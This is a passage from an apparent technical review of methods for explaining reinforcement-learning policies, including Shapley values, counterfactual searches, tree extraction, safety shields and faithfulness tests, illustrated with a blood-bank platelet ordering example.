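The Shapley values also explain the sum of the outputs for all the compressors. If a change in one compressor's level led the policy to shift work to another machine, the total could stay the same, and the Shapley value for that level would be close to zero. Bezold and colleagues found that the compressor levels had little influence overall, but the levels could still matter for deciding which machine runs. A maintenance engineer who cares about wear would need separate values for each compressor.

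The policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's existing controller in a simulation of one representative day. The team also computed Shapley values for a network after only five rounds of training. The level of the first compressor now ranked first, ahead of pressure, and the team concluded that such explanations are only informative for a policy that works reasonably well. But the values may have correctly shown that this network based its output on the level of one compressor, which an engineer would want to know before letting it control the factory's air supply.

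## Asking what would have happened otherwise

A manager who asks why the policy ordered 14 units this Friday usually has another quantity in mind, perhaps the six they expected or the seven the policy ordered a week ago. The answer "because shortages are expensive" is true, but it would be equally true of an order for six or seven, so it doesn't explain the choice of 14.

Rachum and colleagues draw on research in philosophy and psychology suggesting that people rarely ask just "why P?" They usually ask "why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unsaid. If a barn burns down, oxygen is a poor explanation because the neighbors' barns had oxygen too. A lit cigarette in the hay is a good explanation because only this barn had one. The choice of Q therefore determines which causes are worth mentioning. If the manager asks why the order is 14 rather than last Friday's seven, the answer has to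 say what was different about the stock. If the manager asks why it is 14 rather than six, the stock is the same in both cases, so the answer has to compare what each order would lead to.

On this view, an explanation should describe an alternative and what would have come of it. Methods differ in what they change:

| What changes | Question from the blood bank |
|---|---|
| The state | How different would the stock have to be for the policy to order something else? |
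| An action, wherever the policy takes it | What would happen to stockouts if every order of 14 became an order of six? |
| The policy | What is the smallest change to the policy that would reach a lower cost? |
| The past | The bank was three units short last Wednesday. Would a larger order on Tuesday have prevented this? |

### A different stock

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, change the state by searching outward from the present one. They describe each state by a list of factors, some of which are numbers, such as a stock count, and some categories. The distance between two states is

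d(s, s′) = Σ |x_j − x′_j| + (number of categories that differ)

where the sum runs over the numerical factors. Two states at distance 1 are neighbors.

The program queries the policy for its action in each neighbor of the present state. If the action is the same as in the present state, the program moves on to that neighbor's own neighbors. If the action differs, the program records the state and goes no further in that direction. The states it reaches without the action changing form the robustness region, and the closest states in which the policy takes a different action are the minimal counterfactuals. The program's answers are exact because it queries the policy itself rather than a simpler imitation.

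They tried this on a taxi game with 500 states, using one network at three stages of training. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, the untrained network drove into a wall, and its region contained nine states with no obvious connection. The half-trained and fully trained networks both picked up the passenger. Their regions contained three states, which differed only in the passenger's destination, and moving the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. In another state, the taxi had to drive south to reach the passenger. The half-trained network went north, with a region of one state, while the fully trained network went south, with a region of 125 states.

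A small region can therefore mean precision or confusion. Elashkin and Grumberg expect small regions for actions like picking up a passenger and large ones for driving, but forming that expectation requires some idea of what a good policy would do. In a second game, where an agent crosses an empty room, they call a region of two states brittle because shifting the agent by one cell made it turn instead of moving forward. But an empty room may have several equally good routes, so the change of action could be harmless.

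The size of the region would be especially misleading for a blood bank. Under an order-up-to rule, each extra unit on the shelf reduces the order by one. Since adding or removing a single unit changes the action, the region contains little besides the present state, and a simple, nearly optimal rule looks erratic. The rule also ignores the age of the stock, but an analyst couldn't see this from the region. Making one unit a day older takes two steps, removing a unit from one age class and adding one to another, and the order already changes after the first step. The analyst could avoid both problems by treating orders within two units of each other as the same action, or by describing the shelf by the total number of units and their average age.

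The search also passes through states that never occur. On the example Wednesday, the shelf holds two units in their last day, four with four days left and eight with five. If the analyst varies only the five counts and the weekday, this state has 14 neighbors. Seven are impossible because nobody orders on weekends, so certain age classes are always empty on certain days. An eighth has the same stock on a Saturday, when the policy can't order at all. A manager learns nothing useful from the policy's order for this stock on a Tuesday, because that combination never occurs and the network never had to learn a sensible order for it.

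### An alternative that could actually arise

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) looks only for states that the agent could reach from its current one. The method produces advice for the future, as when a bank tells a rejected loan applicant, "If you raise your income, we will approve the loan." The paper distinguishes this from an explanation about the past, such as "Had your income been higher, we would have approved the loan."

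The user names an action, and the program searches for a sequence of steps, A, that leads to a state where the policy would take it. It scores each sequence on three properties, all of which should be low:

- Reachability is the number of steps in A.
- Fidelity is 1 minus the probability that the agent would choose these steps itself.
- Stochastic certainty is 1 minus the probability that the policy takes the named action after A.

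The last of these matters because chance events can spoil the result. The program estimates it by running each sequence ten times, then combines the three scores in a weighted sum and extends the most promising sequences. The printed formulas are slightly inconsistent, since one omits the "1 minus" and the listed weights are all −1. Still, the results suggest that the program did favor short and likely routes.

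Gajcin and Dusparic compared their method with one that uses a generative neural network to alter the state directly. In two small grid games, their alternatives always led to the named action, while the network's did so in 58% of cases in one game and 46% in the other. Their method also scored far better on reachability, but that comparison is less informative because they gave the worst possible score to any of the network's states that a search of up to 20 steps didn't find.

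The program found no alternative in 123 of 500 cases in one game and 77 of 400 in the other. In 80 of those 123 cases and 72 of those 77, a well-trained agent would never take the named action. It can be useful to learn that a policy never takes an action, but when a search stops after 300 rounds without finding an alternative, one may still exist. For Gross's platelet policy, an analyst could check by querying the induced chain, for example to see whether the policy ever orders 20 units.

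### Replacing one order everywhere

In *COOL-MC*, Gross changes an action instead of a state. Every time the platelet policy would order 14 units, the tool substitutes six, then rebuilds the chain and repeats the queries. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of the reachable states, but the probability of a stockout within 200 steps only went from 2.9% to 2.87%, and that of a full store from 1.05% to 1.03%. Gross gives the original stockout figure to only two digits, so it isn't clear that it fell.

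Gross infers that the policy orders 14 when the shelf holds enough stock for a smaller order to suffice. This would be odd for a policy trained to avoid waste, which has more reason to place large orders when stock is low. Stock and order together can't exceed 30, so the shelf holds at most 16 units when the policy orders 14. That could still comfortably cover a day or two of demand.

The result has other possible explanations. These states make up 11.8% of all states, but the chain may visit them on a much smaller share of days. Later orders may also make up the difference. The tool replaces only orders of exactly 14, so the policy can respond to the lower stock by ordering 13 or 20 the next day. An "empty" state also can't follow a day with an order, whether for 14 units or six.

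An invented example shows how the last two could work together. Suppose the policy tops up the stock to 24 units each day, nothing expires, and there are ten units in stock on Tuesday morning.

| | Order of 14 | Replaced by six |
|---|---|---|
| Stock on Wednesday, after a demand of five | 19 | 11 |
| Chance of unmet demand on Wednesday | 0.02% | 11% |
| Order on Wednesday | 5 | 13 |
| Stock on Thursday, after a demand of eight | 16 | 16 |

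The replacement greatly increases the chance that patients go without on Wednesday, but it does not change the probability of an "empty" state on Thursday morning, which is zero in both columns because a delivery arrives.

Fridays are different because no delivery follows until Tuesday. If two units were left on Saturday besides the six that had just arrived, the shelf would be empty by Monday in about 13% of cases. One such Friday in 100 days would raise the stockout probability from 2.9% to roughly 15%. Gross's figure hardly changed, so either the policy very rarely orders 14 on Fridays or plenty of stock is left when it does. The inference therefore looks sound for Fridays, but the result is almost no evidence about the buffer from Monday to Thursday.

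The query P=?(F≤200 unmet) would settle the question, where "unmet" marks any day on which demand exceeds stock. Replacing 14 with six should barely change this probability if the states are well stocked, but should raise it if later orders and arriving deliveries are hiding the effect. An analyst can also check the inference without replacing anything, by computing P=?(F≤200 (order14 ∧ stock<8)) in the original chain. This is the probability that, within 200 steps, the policy orders 14 with fewer than eight units on the shelf.

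A manager would also have little reason to ban orders of 14 while allowing 13 and 15. A more realistic test would cap every order at ten, as might happen if donations fell. The policy could then make up for a small order only by ordering on more days.

### Dearer repairs and a budget that never reaches zero

Gross uses the same method on the bridge maintenance policy in *COOL-MC*. Replacing every minor repair with a major one changes 37 of the 63 possible combinations of work on the three bridges and raises the probability that the budget ever runs out from 1.2 to 22 in a million. Gross concludes that the policy's cautious spending depends on cheap repairs.

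The new probability is still tiny despite the nineteenfold increase, and it may not measure financial strain at all. "Run out" means that the remaining budget is exactly zero. After the replacement, the policy's most common choice costs six instead of four. A full budget of ten covers this once and leaves four, so a second attempt is unaffordable and falls back to no maintenance. If the network keeps making the same choice, the bridges get no repairs until the next cycle for lack of money, but the budget stays at four and never counts as having run out.

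The original policy could also get stuck this way with two left, so its very low probability of running out is weak evidence that it spends cautiously. Gross doesn't report the failure probability after the switch to major repairs, which would show whether the bridges became more likely to fail.

In another test, Gross substituted a major repair for every full bridge replacement, and the failure probability stayed at 3.55%. Gross concludes that replacements can be dropped "at no safety cost". That may be true for this policy. But if the policy rarely chooses a replacement, or mostly chooses one when it can't afford it, removing the option would change little even if well-timed replacements could prevent failures. The best possible policy has no failures, and the test doesn't show whether it needs replacements to do so.

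### The nearest policy with a different result

An operator may not know which action to change. Deshmukh, R. and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation Policies in RL*, let the user name a target for the expected return and search for the most similar policy that achieves it. Their method, COUNTERPOL, minimizes

|J(π) − R_target| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

where π₀ is the original policy, J(π) is the expected return of the new one and R_target is the return the user wants. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two policies distribute probability over the actions, here averaged over the states that the new policy visits. The constant k determines how much closeness counts.

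In practice, the second term held the new policy so close to the original that it often couldn't reach the target. The team therefore replaced π₀ with the current policy after every few training updates. The new policy can then move away from the original in many small steps, so it isn't guaranteed to end up as the nearest policy to the original that reaches the target.

On three simple control tasks, the method ended close to its targets from a range of starting points. Deshmukh and colleagues report that nearer targets needed fewer changes of the reference policy, but their results include clear exceptions. On a pole-balancing task, lowering the return from 368 to 250 took about 1,340 changes on average, while lowering it to 50 took 108.

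A half-trained moon lander with a return of about 50 started slowly, then dropped quickly and landed near the right-hand flag. A new policy with a target return of 100 descended steadily and landed between the flags, and one with a target of 150 also slowed down before touchdown. With a target of 0, the lander fell freely and missed the landing area. An engineer could learn from watching the policies side by side.

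The paper proves that if the target is the highest possible return, the method's objective is the same as that of a family of standard training methods that improve a policy while restricting each change. Gross's training method, proximal policy optimization, belongs to this family. So the "explanation" of how a policy could be as good as possible is whatever policy more training would produce. This may give an operator a useful preview of a retrained policy, but it doesn't explain why the original is weak.

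A blood bank that asked for a 10% lower cost would also be unable to choose whether the reduction came from less waste or fewer shortages.

Rachum and colleagues propose replacing the return with one of their behavior measures, m(π):

|m(π) − m*| + k · D_KL(π₀ ‖ π)

Here m* is the level the user wants. If m is the average Friday order when fewer than ten units are in stock, the manager could ask for the policy closest to the current one that raises m from 12 units to 16. An analyst could then build that policy's induced chain and see how the change affects shortages and waste.

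If the user defines the measure on a fixed list of states, the program can compute it from the policy's outputs without simulating anything, but the list must be long enough. Rachum and colleagues define a driving agent's tendency to collide by its actions in six hand-picked situations. The search could meet its target by changing what the agent does in those six and little else, especially if the agent rarely encounters them and the change barely affects the closeness term. The measure would improve, but the agent would still crash in other situations.

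They also point out that several policies may be equally close, and that different starting points may lead to different ones. They add that the result is another neural network, so someone still has to compare the two policies state by state to find out what changed. Since they have not implemented the adaptation, nobody yet knows how serious these problems are.

### Last Wednesday with a larger order

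After a shortage, a manager is likely to ask about a particular day. Suppose last Wednesday began with six units on the shelf and patients needed nine, so the bank was three short. The manager might ask whether ordering four more units on Tuesday would have helped.

Tuesday's order arrives on Wednesday morning, so the shelf would have held ten units. Demand was nine, so no patient would have gone without. One fresh unit would have been left over, with four days of shelf life remaining on Thursday.

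This answer holds the actual demand fixed. The methods above instead average over everything that might have happened. For a Wednesday, with a mean demand of eight, the two answers are quite different:

| | Six units in stock | Ten units in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Units short, with the actual demand of nine | 3 | 0 |
| Units short on average, over all possible demands | 2.35 | 0.43 |
| Chance of any shortage, over all possible demands | 69% | 18% |

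The manager should use the averages to decide what to order next Tuesday, when Wednesday's demand is still unknown. The fixed demand is better for explaining the incident to a hospital asking whether the bank could have prevented it.

Judging the policy by the fixed demand alone would be a mistake. If patients had needed only three units, the larger order would have left seven on the shelf and looked wasteful, but neither the policy nor the manager could have had that information on Tuesday. In this example, the smaller order also does worse on average, because six units are too few for a typical Wednesday.

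To follow the consequences past Wednesday, an analyst changes Tuesday's order and reruns the policy against the daily demand in the bank's records. With one more unit in stock on Thursday morning, the policy might order less, so its later orders can differ from the ones it actually placed.

The records have to include the requests the bank couldn't meet. If the bank recorded only that it ran short on Wednesday, not by how much, demand could have been seven units or more. There would then be about a 73% probability that four more units would have been enough.

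### Why the probabilities don't settle it

The complete transition function is not always enough to answer such a question. It is nearly enough for the blood bank, because orders do not affect demand in the model, so the analyst can reuse the recorded demand for the alternative.

A transition function normally isn't enough to determine what would have happened under a different action. It gives the probability of each outcome under each action separately, but not how the outcomes under two actions are connected. Suppose that treatment A cures 50% of patients and treatment B cures 60%. If a patient received A and was not cured, these rates don't determine the probability that B would have worked.

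| How the two treatments might be connected | Chance that B would have cured this patient |
|---|---|
| B cures everyone A cures, and a few more | 20% |
| Success with A says nothing about success with B | 60% |
| B cures everyone A fails to cure, and a few others | 100% |

In the first case, A fails to cure 50 of 100 patients, and B would cure ten of those 50, or 20%. In the last case, B would cure all 50. All three cases have the same cure rates, so even a perfect trial couldn't distinguish them, because nobody can give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. The bridge model has the same limitation. It gives the chance that a bridge deteriorates after a minor repair and after a major one, but not whether a particular bridge that deteriorated after a minor repair would have held up after a major one.

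To get a single answer, an analyst has to add an assumption about how chance works. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, propose one called counterfactual stability. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i under the action that the agent took, and p′_i its probability under the alternative. If outcome i happened, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if

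p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

The outcome could have changed from i to j only if the alternative raised the odds of j relative to i. B makes a cure more likely than A does, so switching from A to B could have turned a failure into a cure but not a cure into a failure. Only the first row of the table fits this, so the answer is 20%.

With more than two outcomes, the condition rules out some answers but doesn't determine the probabilities of the rest, so Oberst and Sontag specify a complete mechanism. Each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score happens. To estimate what would have happened under another action, the analyst draws random numbers that fit what actually happened, keeps them, and replaces the original probabilities with those for the other action.

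The assumption is often reasonable, but it can be wrong. Some patients whom A cures may be allergic to B, so B could have failed to cure them even though it works better overall. Data on cure rates can't rule this out, so the case for stability has to come from medical knowledge.

The answer also depends on what the analyst treats as the outcome. If the outcome is demand, the assumption gives the manager's answer, because ordering more doesn't change the probability of any level of demand, so demand would still have been nine. If it is the next morning's entire stock, the method goes wrong. Ordering four more units always leads to a different set of possible stocks, and the observed stock provides no information about the random numbers attached to those. The calculation would in effect draw Tuesday's demand at random again, although the bank has a record of it.

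Replaying recorded demand is simpler. It assumes that hospitals would have requested the same number of units whatever the bank had ordered, and a manager can judge that assumption. It could be wrong if doctors postpone transfusions when they hear that stock is low. A larger order on Tuesday might then have led to more requests on Wednesday, and ten units might not have been enough.

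## Replacing the network with rules a person can read

Split rewards, outcome probabilities, importance scores and what-if answers all give the operator something extra to read, but the network still chooses the orders. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to this whole approach, arguing that whoever makes a decision that can seriously harm people should use a model they can read from the start.

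### The case against explaining a network

Rudin mainly criticizes surrogates, which are simpler models fitted to a network's outputs and presented as explanations of it. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because a surrogate that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary. If a surrogate matches 90% of the time, it gives a false account of one decision in ten, and a user who can't tell which one has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

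A surrogate can also match the outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's predictions, found that race helped reproduce them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

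Many people accept these problems because they expect a complicated model to be more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least when the inputs mean something to people. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more from reading its results and correcting the data. Three rules based on age and past crimes predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs.

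Rudin also points out that people often have information that the model lacks, and that it's hard to combine this with the output of a black box. If the bank's rule is to top up its stock to 24 units and the manager expects six extra units of demand over a holiday, the manager can override the rule and top up to 30. A network that observes only the weekday gives the manager no obvious way to enter the extra demand.

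There are good objections to using readable rules. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* maintains that readable models can't adequately represent many real problems, and cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best results on average, even if nobody can read it. *No silver bullet* questions whether people can identify the reasons for a decision by reading the model at all. Suppose a set of rules checks whether any platelets expire today, then whether it is Friday, and orders 14 units every Friday whether or not any expire. Someone who traces a Friday order through the rules will list the platelets' expiry status as a reason, although it made no difference. A program can quickly find and remove such conditions, but then the readable model needs a computed explanation too.

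### Copying the network into a tree

Rudin's examples are predictions, where a mistake affects one case. A policy is harder to copy because a mistake also changes the next state.

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that copies a network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf containing an action.

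Fitting a tree to the network's recorded decisions, the obvious way to make the copy, tends to fail because stock rarely runs low under a good network, so the records contain few examples of low stock. When the tree orders too little one day, it then has to order in a situation it had hardly any examples of, and that next order may be worse.

Plain imitation also counts every disagreement equally. Bastani and colleagues show the problem with an example roughly like a corridor, with a large reward through a side door near the left end and a slightly smaller reward at the right end. The best policy walks left and takes the door. A copy that always walks left disagrees with it only at the door but earns nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and earns nearly the full reward.

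VIPER deals with both problems in a loop:

1. Run the network in the first round, and the latest tree in every later round, and record the states that come up.
2. Look up the network's action in each of these states and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the data, favoring states where a wrong action is costly.
4. Fit a new tree to this set.
5. After the last round, keep the tree that performed best.

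The weight of a state in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the expected return if the network stays in control, and the minimum is the return after the worst possible action. If the worst order on a Tuesday would lose two points and the worst order on a Friday 20, the Friday is ten times as likely to enter the training set.

Gross's training method doesn't produce Q-values. For such networks, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the network gives each action. The weight is then high wherever some action has a very low probability, even if taking that action would do little harm. With 31 possible orders, most states probably have such an action, so a blood bank would do better to use its simulator to estimate how much harm a wrong order would do.

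| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

An earlier method, which uses the same loop without the weights, needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong.

A tree with 9,757 nodes is too large for a person to read, and even 769 nodes is a lot. Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a program could verify. In simplified Pong, their 31-node tree played perfectly in testing, but the verification program found a starting position near the edge of the screen where it could fail. From there, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't fail from that position. The team added one test to the top of the tree and proved that the new tree never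 loses. They had no such proof for the network, which may have flaws of its own.

A tree can also be learned without copying a network. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a copy performs poorly if no tree can approximate the network well, and *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, instead grow a tree during training and add to it only when the expected reward rises by enough. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, optimize the whole tree for reward and find the results competitive with imitation.

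### Readable rules for ordering stock

A tree may be the wrong form for a blood bank. Suppose the policy tops up the stock to 24 units on Wednesdays:

order = 24 − (x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5)

In an ordinary tree, each test compares one input with a threshold and each leaf contains one fixed order. On a Wednesday three of the five counts can be above zero, and one more unit in any of them changes the order, so the tree would need at least 2,600 leaves for Wednesdays alone. If the total stock is added as an input, 25 leaves are enough. If a leaf may contain a formula, as in the linear model trees that Saulières reviews, one or two leaves are enough. The same policy can therefore look very complicated or trivial, depending on which inputs the tree can test and what its leaves can contain.

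*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Neural Additive Models for Inventory Management* (2023) uses another form. In an additive model, the order is a sum of separate functions, each of a single input:

order = f0(weekday) + f1(x1) + … + f5(x5)

A manager could read each input's contribution from six curves. Topping up to a fixed level fits this form exactly when the stock is below that level. An additive model can also give old units less weight than fresh ones. For example, in the optimal table for a Wednesday with 14 products in stock, the order is four when two products are in their last day and seven when five are. Ignoring the products in their last day and topping up to 16 gives the same two orders. Two matches are weak evidence, but the table may be close to a simple rule even though it looks erratic.

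The best evidence on cost for platelets comes from Haijema and his colleagues, who found that order-up-to rules come close to the optimum. No network can beat the optimal policy in the same model, so the most it could save over an order-up-to rule is the small difference between that rule and the optimal policy. An analyst could run an order-up-to rule in Gross's model and compare its shortages and waste with the network's.

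A large retailer has far more data on each product and no optimal table to compare with. *DeepStock* (2026) describes a compromise in which designers build the idea of a target stock level into the network's training. Since October 2025 at the latest, the method has managed restocking for every product Alibaba sells on its consumer platform. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the structure also made training easier. With it, proximal policy optimization needed seven attempts at choosing its settings to beat a rival method, compared with 32 without it. Planners can read an order as the gap between a target and the current stock, but they still can't see how the network arrives at the target.

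*Deep Learning for Perishable Inventory Systems with Human Knowledge* (2026) gives a reason why such structure might help. A network that learns orders directly has to learn from data that each extra unit in stock reduces the order by one. For goods that don't perish and arrive immediately, the paper proves that building this relationship into the network can reduce errors on new data without ruling out the best policy. The proof doesn't cover platelets, which perish, but it provides a case where a more readable policy may also perform better.

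### Explaining only what is forbidden

Some researchers keep the network and make only its safety limits readable. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) does this for a shield, a program that blocks any action whose risk of breaking a safety requirement exceeds a chosen threshold. A shield is usually a large table of permitted actions, which is as hard to read as the network.

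Several small decision trees replace the table. One sorts states into safe (every action is acceptable), critical (only some are), dangerous (no action is, but nothing has gone wrong yet) and unsafe. A second tree covers the actions available in the operator's current kind of state. If the operator asks about a blocked action, the program also lists the most likely ways that action would end badly.

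For a car on a three-lane highway, the shield's table had 232,216 entries. A single tree for the whole table had 555 nodes, while the tree for sorting states had 57 and the trees for actions averaged 45. These trees reproduce the shield exactly. They are small partly because the team supplied useful terms, such as the distance to the nearest car. Rieder and colleagues measure how understandable the trees are only by their size, and leave a user study to future work.

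The risk of an action is calculated as if the agent will take the safest action at every later step. If the threshold is above zero, the network may take riskier permitted actions, so the actual risk can be higher than the operator expects. A blood bank could use a shield to block Friday orders that leave too high a chance of an empty shelf by Monday. The manager could then read why an order of four is forbidden, but not why the network chose 14 from the permitted orders.

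### Learning rules from recorded decisions

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) describes the policy itself in rules. Inductive logic programming searches for the shortest set of logical rules that fits a list of examples. Here, each example pairs a state with the agent's action. People must first define the terms the rules may use.

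In one experiment, two simulated robots fetched shelves in a warehouse. One of the learned rules was to move forward if the robot is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north. The rules accounted for about 8% of the robots' actions at the start of training and almost 30% by the end, which still left most actions without a correct rule. The measure also doesn't penalize a rule for applying when the robot did something else, so it can make the rules look more accurate than they are.

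The rules for picking up a shelf improved most during training, while those for movement hardly improved. Veronese and colleagues suggest this is because a robot can move to the same place in many ways, for instance by turning left three times instead of right once. Their terms also don't include the direction the robot is facing, so unless "north" means "ahead", no rule written in them could reliably predict when a robot will move forward.

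Even short rules are easy to misread. Under one rule, the robot loads when a wanted shelf is at distance zero to both the east and the south. This seems to put the robot and the shelf in the same cell, but the paper describes the robot as one cell below the shelf.

### Explanations in ordinary language

An operator may prefer to ask a question and get a written answer. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for policies that tilt mobile phone antennas. When an operator asks "When will you uptilt?", a language model translates the question into a database query, which retrieves matching decisions from the policy's records. A clustering program finds the conditions these decisions usually share, and a fixed template turns them into text. A typical answer lists conditions such as low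 throughput and below-medium interference, with the percentage of cases they cover.

The language model never writes the explanation. The team tried three models for this, but the models left out some information and made mistakes presenting the rest. Other systems rely more on a language model. In Towers's method, for example, the model summarizes the rewards the agent predicts for its next steps, and Terra and colleagues mention a navigation system that gives a language model scores for the most influential inputs. In both systems, the model can add a plausible reason that its input doesn't support.

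Terra and colleagues check their explanations by converting the text back into rules. They compare these rules with the recorded decisions and let the rules control the antennas in a simulator. The reward combines coverage and signal quality.

| Controller | Agreement with the network | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Network | | 11.08 |
| Rules with two levels (low, high) | 70% | 10.88 |
| Two-level rules from an earlier method | 72% | 10.54 |
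| Rules with six levels | 79% | 9.94 |
| Rules with six levels, tuned for agreement | 80% | 10.10 |

The rules that agreed least with the network performed best, losing only about 2% of its reward. The differences are small, but they fit the corridor example, where the copy with more disagreements was far better. In a pole-balancing task, Terra and colleagues' rules matched about 73% of the agent's actions but earned only about 17% of the highest return. Readable rules can balance a pole, since Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score in a similar task with three nodes. Terra and colleagues fitted their rules only to past decisions, without VIPER's correction for the states that the rules lead to.

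Running the rules can show that a condition is false, but it can miss a false reason. Suppose a language model writes that the policy orders 14 units on Fridays with low stock because it expects a holiday. An analyst can check the part about Fridays against the records. Gross's network receives no information about holidays, so the reason is false, but the rule would still pass because the reason doesn't affect the order. To catch this, someone has to check that the network receives the input each reason mentions, then test whether changing that input changes the order.

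### Deploying the rules or keeping the network

If the bank deploys the readable rules instead of a network, it doesn't need to check whether the two match. It still has to check that the rules work, as the flaw in the Pong tree shows, and it may lose some performance. Saulières describes a tree for a video game that came closer to the network's performance as it grew deeper, but became harder to interpret.

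If the bank keeps the network and uses rules only to describe it, it keeps the network's performance, but Rudin's objection about the one wrong explanation in ten still applies. The objection is weaker for a policy like Gross's because the chain for the stockout query has only 5,209 states, so an analyst can compare the rules with the network in every one and give the manager a list of exceptions. The software can also run both each morning and withhold the explanation whenever their orders differ.

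The objection about reasons is harder to answer. A tree might test the weekday, while the network infers it from which age classes are empty. The two would place the same orders in every state of the chain. But if a database fault made one of those classes appear empty, the network's order could change while the tree's might not, and a manager who relied on the tree would look for the fault in the wrong place.

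Rudin accepts that a black box can help establish what level of performance is possible. A blood bank could train a network for that purpose, compare it with an order-up-to rule in the same model, and deploy the network only if it saves enough blood or prevents enough shortages to justify a policy the manager can't read.

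## Testing whether an explanation is true of the policy

If the bank keeps the network, the manager depends on explanations that may be false. Suppose the software attributes an order of 14 units to the need to build up stock for the weekend. A manager would find this convincing because they would do the same. But if the network actually uses the empty age classes to infer the day, the explanation won't prepare the manager for an odd order after a fault in the stock records.

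Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, ask researchers to distinguish plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which correctly describe how the model reached its decision. They also want faithfulness judged by degree, because they think a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) shows how a sensible explanation can be wrong about a policy. In its example, two policies for a survival game take the same action in the same situation but follow different rules. Someone who knows the game could write one sensible explanation for both, and it would be wrong about at least one of them.

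Some explanations describe what the policy does, and others say why it does it. An analyst can check the claim "The policy orders more on Fridays than on Thursdays" by running the network. Checking "The policy orders more because it is Friday" requires an experiment in which the day changes and the stock doesn't. Rachum and colleagues cite a warning that researchers often propose explanation methods without defining what the methods explain, which makes it hard to compare two methods on the same question.

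### How closely a copy matches

A surrogate approximates what the policy does, so its fidelity can be measured by how often the two choose the same action. Suppose a set of rules places the same order as the network in 97% of the 5,209 states in Gross's chain for the stockout query. The rules still differ from the network in about 156 states, and the effect of those differences depends on which states they occur in.

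In a hypothetical example, surrogate A orders one unit more or less than the network in 156 well-stocked states between Monday and Thursday. These states account for 30% of all orders. Surrogate B differs from the network in 156 low-stock states on Friday mornings, where the network orders 14 units and surrogate B orders six. One Friday in 20 starts in such a state.

With two older units left on Saturday, an order of six leads to an empty shelf by Monday in about 13% of cases, as in the earlier example of a replaced order, and an order of 14 almost never does. The surrogate therefore adds 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.7%, to the weekly risk. The network's own weekly risk is about 0.2%, which is what gives 2.9% over 14 weeks. With surrogate B in control, the probability of an empty shelf within 100 days becomes

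1 − (1 − 0.009)^14 ≈ 12%

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement by state | 97% | 97% |
| Agreement weighted by visits (share of orders) | 70% | 99% |
| Probability of an empty shelf in 100 days | about 3% | about 12% |

Weighting states by visits favors the wrong surrogate here, though it seems fairer than counting every state once because rare states usually matter little. A good policy rarely lets stock run low, so the states where a mistake does the most harm get almost no weight. To address the same problem, Bastani and colleagues weighted states by the harm a wrong action would do.

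Comparing outcome probabilities catches surrogate B, but it can miss large differences in the orders. When Gross changed every order of 14 to an order of six in *COOL-MC*, the stockout probability hardly changed, although the altered policy differed from the original in 11.8% of states. A manager who wants to know what the policy will order tomorrow also needs the agreement figures.

The 97% may also overstate the agreement, because Gross's chain includes weekends and the half of each day after the order, when there is nothing to decide. If only 2,000 of the 5,209 states involved a real choice, 156 differences would mean 92% agreement. A surrogate in control of the bank can also reach states outside the network's chain, and none of these percentages cover those states.

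Common actions can hide rare ones in the same way. Terra and colleagues fitted rules to a policy for a weak car that has to rock its way up a hill. Rules with two levels per input matched 87.9% of the recorded actions, but only 62.7% when each possible action counted equally. Rules with seven levels matched better on both measures, at 89.0% and 87.8%, but did worse when used to control the car. They scored −87.5, against −69.7 for the two-level rules, where −100 is failure.

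### Moving the tunnel

The best-known test of claims about why an agent acts comes from *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019). They studied saliency maps, which color the parts of an image where a change most affects the network's output. In 11 papers on agents that play Atari games, they found 46 claims based on such maps. Forty of these offered an explanation of the agent's behavior. Only three came with any further experiment.

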